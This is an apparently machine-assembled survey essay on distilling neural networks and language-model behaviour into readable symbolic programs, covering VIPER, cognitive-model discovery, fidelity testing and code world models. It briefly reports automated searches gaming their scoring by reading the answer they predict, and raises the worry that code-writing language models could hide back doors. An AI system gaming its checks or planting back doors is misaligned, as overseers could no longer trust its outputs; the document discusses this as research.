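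A program that describes a decision-maker also has to reproduce its mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) starts from wrong answers that people and language models gave to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid becomes another. For each wrong answer, a language model has to make a limited set of edits to a correct program so that it produces that answer. This yielded 93,855 programs for people's answers, across 723 puzzles. Each program is only a guess about where the reasoning went wrong, because different edits can produce the same wrong grid.

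### Copying a policy where mistakes are costly

A decision tree that imitates a network can fail badly after one wrong move. Suppose the tree learns to drive from states that a good network visited. If the tree drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches states that the network never entered, and it has no examples of how to recover. The usual remedy is to let the tree drive, label each state it reaches with the action the network would take, add these examples to the training data and fit a new tree.

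VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), also makes the tree concentrate on states where a mistake is costly. It chooses training states with a probability proportional to

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minimum over actions *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the network's policy. *V*(*s*) is the same estimate for the action the network chooses. The weight is therefore the estimated reward the agent would lose by taking the worst available action instead of the network's choice.

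On an open road, steering slightly left might be worth 10 and slightly right 9, so the weight is 1. Beside a cliff, the values might be 10 and −90, so the weight is 100. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are beside a cliff. They make up 1 per cent of the original data, but their total weight is 1,000, against 990 for the others, so they fill about half of the new training set. A small tree can then use some of its few questions on cliffs.

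VIPER's trees performed as well as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at playing two versions of the video game Pong, one simpler than the other. Because the trees were small and explicit, the researchers could also prove properties of them, such as that the tree for the simpler version of Pong never loses.

VIPER is designed to produce a good policy, not necessarily an accurate description of the network. It chooses the tree's training examples using weights based on estimates of future reward. If those estimates wrongly treat "urgent" and "not urgent" as equally good for feverish infants, VIPER will rarely choose such patients. The tree may then get the network's behaviour wrong in cases where a hospital would want to know about it.

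More recent methods write the policy as a short program. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write many Python programs that could explain an agent's observed behaviour, favouring short, fast ones. The language model must describe the agent as following fixed rules, even if the agent is planning towards a goal, and a separate noise model allows for deviations from those rules. Such a program may predict routine behaviour well. But if a robot plans its route and the program describes only its usual turns, the program will predict the wrong route when somebody blocks a corridor.

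Language models can write such programs, including ones that describe how language models behave. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) compared how people and four language models play rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with patterns that a careful player could exploit. A system called AlphaEvolve used a language model to repeatedly improve a program that predicted the player's next move. It scored each program on how well it predicted games it hadn't been fitted to, and on how hard the code would be to understand, estimated from the number and variety of its operations and variables.

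The strongest language models won more often than people. For both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the simplest of the best programs learned the value of each move and kept a model of the opponent. Gemini's program modelled the opponent in more detail and also considered what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Wang and colleagues warn that the programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour. AlphaEvolve worked only from the moves, so it is still a hypothesis that Gemini considers the moves it didn't make. Researchers could test a similar hypothesis on the activations of a model whose weights are available.

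### An expert's model with a network as its critic

Program searches start with little or no theory, but experts who already have a theory can use a network to find what the theory lacks. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, did this with about 12.5 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. In the dilemmas they used, an empty car heads for one group of pedestrians and can swerve into another.

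Their readable model gives each side a value:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

In the first sum, *l*ᵢ is 1 if a character of type *i*, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, is on that side, and *u*ᵢ is how much people value that type. In the second, *f*ₘ is 1 if moral principle *m* applies to the side, and *λ*ₘ is its weight. The model began with two principles. A side loses value if the car has to swerve to save it, and also if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability that someone saves the left side is

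e^*v*(left) / (e^*v*(left) + e^*v*(right))

One cycle of improvement went as follows.

1. **Compare the accuracy.** On decisions that neither had seen, the readable model was right 76.3 per cent of the time and a neural network 77.4 per cent. The network had the same information but no restrictions on how to combine it, so the readable model was probably missing something.
2. **Find where the network does better.** In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. People saved the woman 77.9 per cent of the time. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the readable model only 41.1 per cent.
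3. **Name what is missing.** Both penalties counted against the woman and outweighed the difference in value between her and the cat. The same thing happened in other dilemmas with one person and one animal, so the researchers added a principle that people come before animals. Another group of errors suggested a principle about age.
4. **Fit the model again.** Accuracy rose to 77.1 per cent, which closed 0.8 of the 1.1 points between the readable model and the network.

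The researchers added six principles, two of which they had found by inspection. The other four were contrasts the game's designers had built in, such as male against female, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from inspecting the network's successes. The next comparison showed that people often didn't favor criminals over animals, a pattern the designers hadn't planned.

With enough data, the network performed equally well with or without the six contrasts as extra inputs. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it was already constructing them. That is plausible, but the network may reach the same answers in another way, and only an intervention on its internal activity could show which is true.

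### Why the network is a better critic than the data

It might seem simpler to compare the readable model with people's decisions directly. The same researchers explain why they don't in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). Let *f* be the true tendency to choose one side, *g* the readable model's prediction, and *y* the data, which equal *f* plus noise with variance σ². Then

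average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

The readable model often differs most from the data in the noisiest cases. A network trained on millions of decisions averages out much of this noise, so comparing the readable model with the network is a better way to find what the readable model lacks.

In the dilemma where the predictions differed most from the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The readable model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent. The sampling error for 649 people is only about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 99.4 per cent result, and the choices may have been recorded wrongly. An expert who trusted the data would have invented a principle to explain that result. But a network may also smooth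 away a real but rare exception.

After four rounds on a slightly larger set of decisions, the readable model's accuracy had risen from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's. Agrawal and colleagues then tested some of the discoveries in new experiments, having registered their predictions in advance. When the choice was between a person and a dog, people saved criminals between 11 and 28 per cent less than they saved other humans. Agrawal and colleagues also predicted that people would excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four tests of this prediction were significant. A plain sum of values can't express this effect, because the adult changes how much the children's offence counts.

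Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. Each of these was wrong about 23.2 per cent of decisions, so they could disagree on as many as 46.4 per cent if their errors never overlapped. The actual figure is surely much lower, but someone who wants a description of the network has to measure the agreement directly.

That is easier for a triage network than for people. If the network always gives the same output for the same patient, σ² is zero, so a doctor can compare the rules with the network directly and treat every disagreement as a real difference.

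*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* removes the need for millions of decisions about one task. Its model, Centaur, is a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. In one experiment, fewer than 100 participants chose between two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested a rule: choose the product with more good ratings, and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers scored models by

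AIC = 2*k* − 2 log *L*

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *L* is the probability the model gives to the actual choices, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. In the cases that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average, and the score fell to 71.7. The concepts had been right from the start. The mistake was in how the rule combined them.

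### Automatic theories of human and animal choice

Other recent systems automate more of this work. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs that predict choices in a task where the subject learns which option gives the most reward. For each of three species, the resulting programs beat the best models scientists had written. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, a system that rewards simplicity as well as accuracy. Some new predictions from its programs held up in existing data.

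SPICE is closer to extraction from a network. According to *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, it first trains a recurrent network on people's choices, then searches for short equations that describe how the network's internal quantities change. In simulations with known equations, it recovered them accurately. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) compares equation searches with using language models to propose programs. Language models can propose almost any kind of program but inherit biases from their training text, while equation searches depend more on the data but can express fewer ideas. The language models' bias may help when a task has a well-studied literature, but it could steer the search toward familiar explanations when a network has learned something nobody has described.

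Automatic searches also exploit gaps in the scoring. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that checks each program before scoring it. The program must give the same output for the same input. It must not read the choice it is supposed to predict, and changing later data must not alter an earlier prediction. A separate step removes redundant parameters.

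In a planning task, DisCo's programs scored an average of 221 (lower is better), compared with 258 for the standard model that the search started from. Without the checks and the removal of parameters, the average improved to 158. But 17.8 per cent of the accepted programs gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5 per cent used the choice they were meant to predict, and Kwon and colleagues suspect that such violations produced the lower scores. A search that began from a different standard model scored about the same with and without these safeguards. Anyone who extracts rules from a network's past decisions needs similar checks. For example, a field such as "sent to resuscitation room" would predict the triage decision very well, because staff fill it in after the decision is made.

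DisCo also produced a rival explanation of how people learn when the best of three options keeps changing. The standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, whereas DisCo's has a single rate and gradually reduces the value of an option while a person isn't choosing it. An experiment could distinguish them, because if people forget, they should be slower to return to an option the longer they have ignored it.

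### Checking a readable model against the network

Fidelity, or agreement with the network, means little without a baseline. If the network classifies 95 per cent of patients as not urgent, a rule that classifies every patient as not urgent has a fidelity of 95 per cent. Researchers should therefore report agreement separately for each possible decision.

Rare inputs need their own tests because a random sample can miss them. Suppose the rules are wrong about every feverish infant under a month old, and that such infants are one patient in 1,000. Fidelity is then 99.9 per cent, and a random test on 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including none of these infants. With 3,000 patients, the chance is still 5 per cent. It is better to build test cases for each small group that the experts care about, and for unusual combinations, such as a fever in a patient whose beta-blockers keep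 the pulse low.

Small disagreements add up when a policy makes many decisions in a row. If a readable model agrees with the network on 99 per cent of steps and the errors are independent, the share of 100-step episodes without a single disagreement is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. To get through 95 per cent of such episodes without one, the model would have to agree on about 99.95 per cent of steps.

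Real errors are rarely independent. If the same 1 per cent of disagreements all fell in a tenth of the episodes, the other nine tenths would have none. But one disagreement can cause more by taking the agent into states that the readable model handles badly. Researchers will miss this if they only run tests with the network controlling the agent, so they should also test with the readable model in control. Some disagreements are harmless, and VIPER's weights can be used to count the harmful ones more heavily.

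Even if a network and the program extracted from it agree on every output, they may compute those outputs differently, and interventions can test this. With the binary adder, researchers could run the network on two numbers and, at a step where the carry is 0, replace the hidden state with one that has the same output digit but a carry of 1. If the network adds the way the extracted program does, the next output digit must flip. The digit after that must also flip if the two input digits at the next step differ, and stay the same if they match. A program that converts both numbers to ordinary integers before adding them would give the same sums, but it has no carry to change, so it can't be used to predict the result of this experiment. If the network's digits didn't flip as expected, either the network keeps another copy of the carry or the extracted program describes a different way of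 adding.

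## Whether the route can work for large general models

A few lines of Python can describe a network that adds binary numbers. People who agree about such small networks disagree about whether anyone could write a similar description of a large language model, which has billions of weights and performs thousands of different tasks. In much of this debate, people conflate three claims: that a readable equivalent exists, that it is short enough to read, and that somebody could find it.

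### What successful interpretability would imply

Supporters argue that anyone who expects full interpretability to succeed should expect this route to succeed too. Fully interpreting a network means recovering the algorithm that training stored in its weights, in terms a person can follow, and supporters consider such a description already a symbolic system. On this view, artificial neurons are just the parts that run the learned program. Ordinary computers also consist of billions of simple, uniform parts, and people explain a spreadsheet without describing the transistors.

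The inference holds for a complete interpretation, but most results in the field are partial. Researchers can find a "desperate" direction and measure its effect on blackmail while leaving nearly all of the model undescribed. Such work could keep succeeding for years without producing a program that could replace any part of the model.

The comparison with computers also has a weak point, because a trained network never had the names, comments and structure that help people read source code. Programmers write a spreadsheet's source code to be read, and a compiler then turns it into machine instructions that lack the names, the comments and much of the structure.

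Supporters can fairly point to chess. Programmers once wrote evaluation functions by hand, from concepts like material and king safety, and their programs became strong enough to beat the world champion. Neural networks later evaluated positions better, so the hand-written concepts were missing something, but they captured much of what matters in a position.

### How large the equivalent might be

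It is easy to prove that some symbolic equivalent exists, and the proof is almost worthless. Take a network that reads four measurements through one layer of 200 ReLU units and outputs a score. Each unit is either on or off, and while none of them switches, the score is a plain weighted sum of the measurements. A decision tree could therefore ask which units are on and then apply the right sum. The number of different sums is at most

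C(200,0) + C(200,1) + C(200,2) + C(200,3) + C(200,4) = 66,018,451

where C(200,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of 200. The network itself has only 1,201 weights and offsets. A tree with 66 million endings would match it perfectly and explain nothing, and the numbers for a language model would be astronomically larger.

However, this is mainly an argument against decision trees. To decide whether an odd number of 20 symptoms is present, a tree that checks one symptom at a time needs 2²⁰ endings, over a million, but a program can count the symptoms in one line. A language with loops, functions and reusable definitions may be able to describe briefly what a tree cannot. Nobody knows how often that is true of what large networks learn.

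Critics also point out that a short program can exist without anyone being able to find it. This is a strong objection to abandoning neural networks and searching for programs directly. The proposal keeps networks for the learning, but the objection also applies to translating what they learn into symbols. Michaud and colleagues' method failed to extract base-3 addition from a small network, even though the program is simple enough for schoolchildren to learn.

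### Complexity that comes from the world

The best argument against the route is that translating a network into symbols can't get rid of the complexity of what the network represents. A model trained on all kinds of text has to represent cooking, tax law, grief and organic chemistry, because people write about all of them. Any other system that predicted text equally well would need to contain about as much. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved a similar general result, that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

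But a long description may still be readable in parts. An encyclopedia is too long to memorise, yet a reader can look up penguins and correct the entry. If a chatbot were written entirely in well-organised code, one line might state that penguins live in Antarctica. Changing that line to say Canada should make penguins appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. An expert needs to be able to understand and change each part without reading the rest, and that depends on how the description is organised as much as on its length.

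Perception is harder to organise this way. A photograph reaches a computer as millions of numbers, and no one can write readable rules that count the palm trees from those numbers. The category "palm tree" has no exact boundary, and trees appear in different light, at different angles and behind other things. Any program that could count them would probably contain a lot of arithmetic that nobody could usefully name.

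A more limited goal is to make only the policy symbolic and leave perception and much of the system's knowledge in networks. This could work because a system may know a vast amount about the world but choose between options in a fairly simple way. A symbolic policy would help a hospital, which mostly wants to know why one patient was put ahead of another. The system would still have the problems of concept bottleneck models, including scores that carry information beyond the concepts they are named after.

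### Many small influences

Another objection is that in a trained network, many parts weakly influence many others, and these weak influences add up. Researchers have worked out in detail how an image network called InceptionV1 detects curves, but the weak influences could make it hard to extend that explanation to fur and noses, and finally to how the network tells cats from dogs.

Suppose a score depends on 10 strong contributions of size 1 and 10,000 weak ones of size 0.01. If the weak ones are positive or negative at random, their total is typically about

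0.01 × √10,000 = 1

which is as much as one strong contribution. A readable model that includes only the strong ones will then be roughly right on most inputs. But on an unusual input where 5,500 of the weak contributions are positive and 4,500 negative, they add up to 10, as much as all the strong ones together.

Reverse engineering a large network into detailed pseudocode will probably recover the large, obvious flows of information and miss much of the rest. An audit based on that pseudocode could catch obvious faults, but it couldn't establish that no others exist. It would be more realistic to start with a general argument, made before training, for why a system should behave well, and then use interpretability to check the details the argument depends on.

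This argument is a convincing reason to distrust guarantees, but a weaker reason to give up on readable models. A nurse who wants to know the main reason for a decision doesn't need to know the 10,000 weak influences on it. The argument also depends on the weak influences having no common pattern. If thousands of them came from a single concept, naming that concept would explain them all.

### Reverse engineering and engineering

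Researchers who want a capable system that people understand can try to reverse engineer one that nobody understands yet, or they can try to engineer one by starting with designs that people already understand, such as explicit planners, and making them more capable. Engineers in other fields usually make products secure by restricting how people build them, because it is much harder to prove anything about a product built without such restrictions.

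Reverse engineering might still be easier, just as checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The comparison holds only if people can recognise a correct interpretation when they see it. The dispute over causal abstraction gives some reason to doubt that they can, since a flexible enough translation can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use.

Both approaches are also limited by how well a reader can understand a program. A large program can have sensible names and comments throughout and still contain bugs that its programmers never noticed. Even a tiny program can be hard to predict. For example, a program might repeatedly change a whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one. The number 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. An expert could understand every symbol in a policy and still have to run it to find out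 what it does.

### Letting a language model write the program

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a forum post, suggests having a language model write a readable program for a task instead of translating the network itself. People would check the program, which would then make the decisions. They wouldn't need to understand the language model, just as mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. In the post's main example, the program gives medical advice, and reviewers confirm that no input can make it recommend homeopathy. If the program chooses treatments from a fixed list, they only have to read the list, but checking would be much harder if it composed its own sentences.

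With this approach, people can read each concept's role in the code instead of discovering it by experiment. But the program explains only its own decisions. According to the post, it may work quite differently from the model that wrote it, so studying it can't reveal a fault in a network that a hospital already uses. The program is also limited to what the language model can express in code. People can recognise faces without being able to write a program that does so, and language models may also have abilities they can't write as code.

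The post answers doubts about feasibility by arguing that if no readable program could do a chief executive's job, then nobody could fully interpret a neural network that does it, because a full interpretation would be such a program. This is correct about which programs exist, but translating a network into a program and writing one directly could still have different success rates. A translator starts with a network that already does the job, while a programmer has to work out how to do it.

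Critics in the comments on the post expect hand-written rules to break on unusual cases, even in tasks as ordinary as judging whether a review is positive. The reply is that older symbolic systems were mainly short of labour. IBM's Watson took a large team four years, whereas a fleet of language models might do a thousand years of work over a weekend. That would help if rules are missing, but if the problem is that rules interact in confusing ways, human reviewers would have a thousand years of work to check. They would also have to be confident that the models hadn't hidden a back door in it.

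### Programs that describe an environment

Researchers have tested an easier version of this idea, in which a language model writes code that describes how an environment works, and the code helps to choose actions. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the written rules of a game and records of random play. The model wrote Python functions for the legal moves, their results and the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the functions with every recorded move, and the model revised its code until it passed or ran out of attempts. A standard search program then used the code to choose moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games, including games invented for the study.

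Those players received the rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, provides neither the rules nor the goal. Frontier systems scored below 1 per cent on it in March 2026. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against all observations so far and uses it to plan. Using GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent on a measure that compares its progress and number of actions with those of people.

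Two months later, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested which parts of that design mattered. One version of the agent only had to keep written notes about the game. A second also had to keep a program, a third also had to simplify that program regularly, and a fourth also had to check that it reproduced every recorded screen exactly. All four could run short scripts. The table gives their average scores in per cent.

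| Language model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The version with checks did best every time, but its lead over plain notes ranged from 2 to 13 points, and each version played each game only once. Using a better language model often made more difference than adding checks. With GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the agent with checks completed every level and scored about 99 per cent. The agent with plain notes also completed every level, using 41 per cent fewer actions than people.

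A strong model therefore doesn't need an explicit program to play these games well. That counts against the hope that AI systems will become readable simply because readable models help them perform. The programs also describe the games rather than the agents. An agent could ignore its own planner, so reading the program would show what the agent had written down about the game, but not what decided its next move. In Lehrach and colleagues' system, by contrast, the search and the code determined the move.

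### When a checked program is wrong

Checking a program instead of a network is also difficult. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a small board game with a tiebreak that decides only 2.5 per cent of randomly played games but about half of those between competent players. A language model that hadn't been told about the tiebreak wrote code that passed every test on a sample of random games. The code was also right about at least 98 per cent of the positions in competent play. But a player who used it to plan scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 per cent in an equal match.

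The expected harm from a missing rule is

harm = cost in play × (1 − *r*)ᴺ

where *r* is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and *N* is the number of games tested. A hundred random games would miss this tiebreak only 8 per cent of the time, but much rarer rules can escape thousands of tests, like rare patients in a random test of fidelity.

The language models reliably coded rules they had been told, but more examples did not fix code that lacked a rule. Even when the models saw positions in which the missing rule applied, they did not work it out. The ARC-AGI-3 agents did work out unknown rules, perhaps because they could choose their own experiments and spend hours on each game. But when code is written from a description, an expert such as a doctor who states a missing rule may help more than a thousand further patient records.

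Better-chosen tests helped too. In a game that Aguilar Martín built to defeat random testing, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

### Beyond small games

Richer environments are still difficult for programs of this kind. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models write complete simulations of Atari games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from 1984, they scored 48.7 per cent for predicting what follows the chosen action, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier method, and verified five of eight subgoals.

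Part of the problem is that the symbols may not be known in advance. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) says that earlier systems quickly learn how an environment works when someone supplies the symbols, but that this is not enough when the symbols and the goal are unknown and keep changing. *One Life to Learn* describes earlier work as limited to simple, predictable environments with plenty of data and human guidance. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) finds that world models written as code are easy to verify and reuse but have to be made separately for each environment, while learned models are more faithful but harder to verify.

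Some researchers combine symbols with neural networks. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of a visual world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic images. The palm-tree problem suggests dividing the work this way.

### A world model that makes no decisions

The policy-free world model that Ruthenis proposes in *Research Agenda* would avoid the problem of finding what each representation does in a decision, because people would make the decisions themselves. They would consult the model about how to enhance human intelligence, for instance.

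The main evidence that such a model is possible is that people seem to have one. Working memory holds only a few items, yet people understand cells and economies by breaking them into parts, and each step is simple given the steps before it. *Research Agenda* infers that the world itself has this layered structure. If so, a process that compressed enough varied data would discover the layers, because storing a shared pattern once takes less space than repeating it. To keep the result readable, the process would measure its length in a language such as Python, where a neural network is long because every weight has to be written out.

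Whether this keeps networks out depends on the numbers. The process minimises

length of the model + length of the data once the model is known

Suppose a symbolic model compresses some data to 10,000 gigabytes, and adding a 7-gigabyte network would shorten this by 0.1%. The network would save 10 gigabytes and add 7, so the process would include it. The process would leave it out only if readable rules could save as much while taking up less than 7 gigabytes, which critics of the whole route doubt. *Research Agenda* accepts that the argument depends on the world having the right structure.

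The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because people can't explain some of their own abilities. They can name a cat and reason about it but can't say how they recognise one, and native speakers follow grammar rules they couldn't state. Ruthenis thinks it would be enough to understand a model as well as people understand their own thoughts. That may be enough for looking up facts, but such an understanding would leave out much of what makes an expert good at the job.

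Commenters raised two further problems. There are endless facts to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, so a system may need goals of its own to decide which are worth learning. The world also contains agents, and an accurate model of it would have to model them. Ruthenis replies that people can choose the data and could restrict it to biology or physics. If building a powerful world model without an agent attached proves harder than expected, that would be a reason to scale back the agenda. The work was at an early stage in 2025. The theory of how to learn abstractions was well developed, but there was hardly any plan for sorting raw data into sets from which to learn them.

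### Results that would count against each position

These positions make different predictions, though their supporters rarely state them in a form that anyone could test.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds algorithms that people can rewrite | Readable models of larger networks stay manageable and predict the effects of new interventions | Extraction keeps failing as networks grow, even on tasks with known short programs |
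| The world's complexity survives translation | Every accurate readable model of a general system is enormous and hard to divide into parts | Someone rewrites a general model as parts that people can understand and edit separately, with little loss |
| Many small influences defeat detailed pseudocode | Edits based on the readable model fail on new kinds of input | Such edits work on new kinds of input without adjustment |
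| Language models can write the program directly | Readable programs catch up with networks on open-ended tasks as coding improves | Coding improves but the gap remains, or the programs become too tangled to review |
| Compression yields a readable world model | The shortest models of varied data consist of simple, layered definitions | Networks still give the shortest total length after paying for every weight |

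The most informative measurement may be how quickly a readable model's errors fall as it gets longer. Suppose the share of decisions on which it disagrees with the network is proportional to *L*^(−*a*), where *L* is its length. Raising fidelity from 90 to 99 per cent requires a tenfold fall in errors, so the length must grow by a factor of 10^(1/*a*). A 1,000-line program would grow to 100,000 lines if *a* is 0.5, which a team could maintain, but to ten trillion lines if *a* is 0.1. Researchers could estimate *a* for one task at a time in a large model, long before anyone could attempt a readable version of the whole model.
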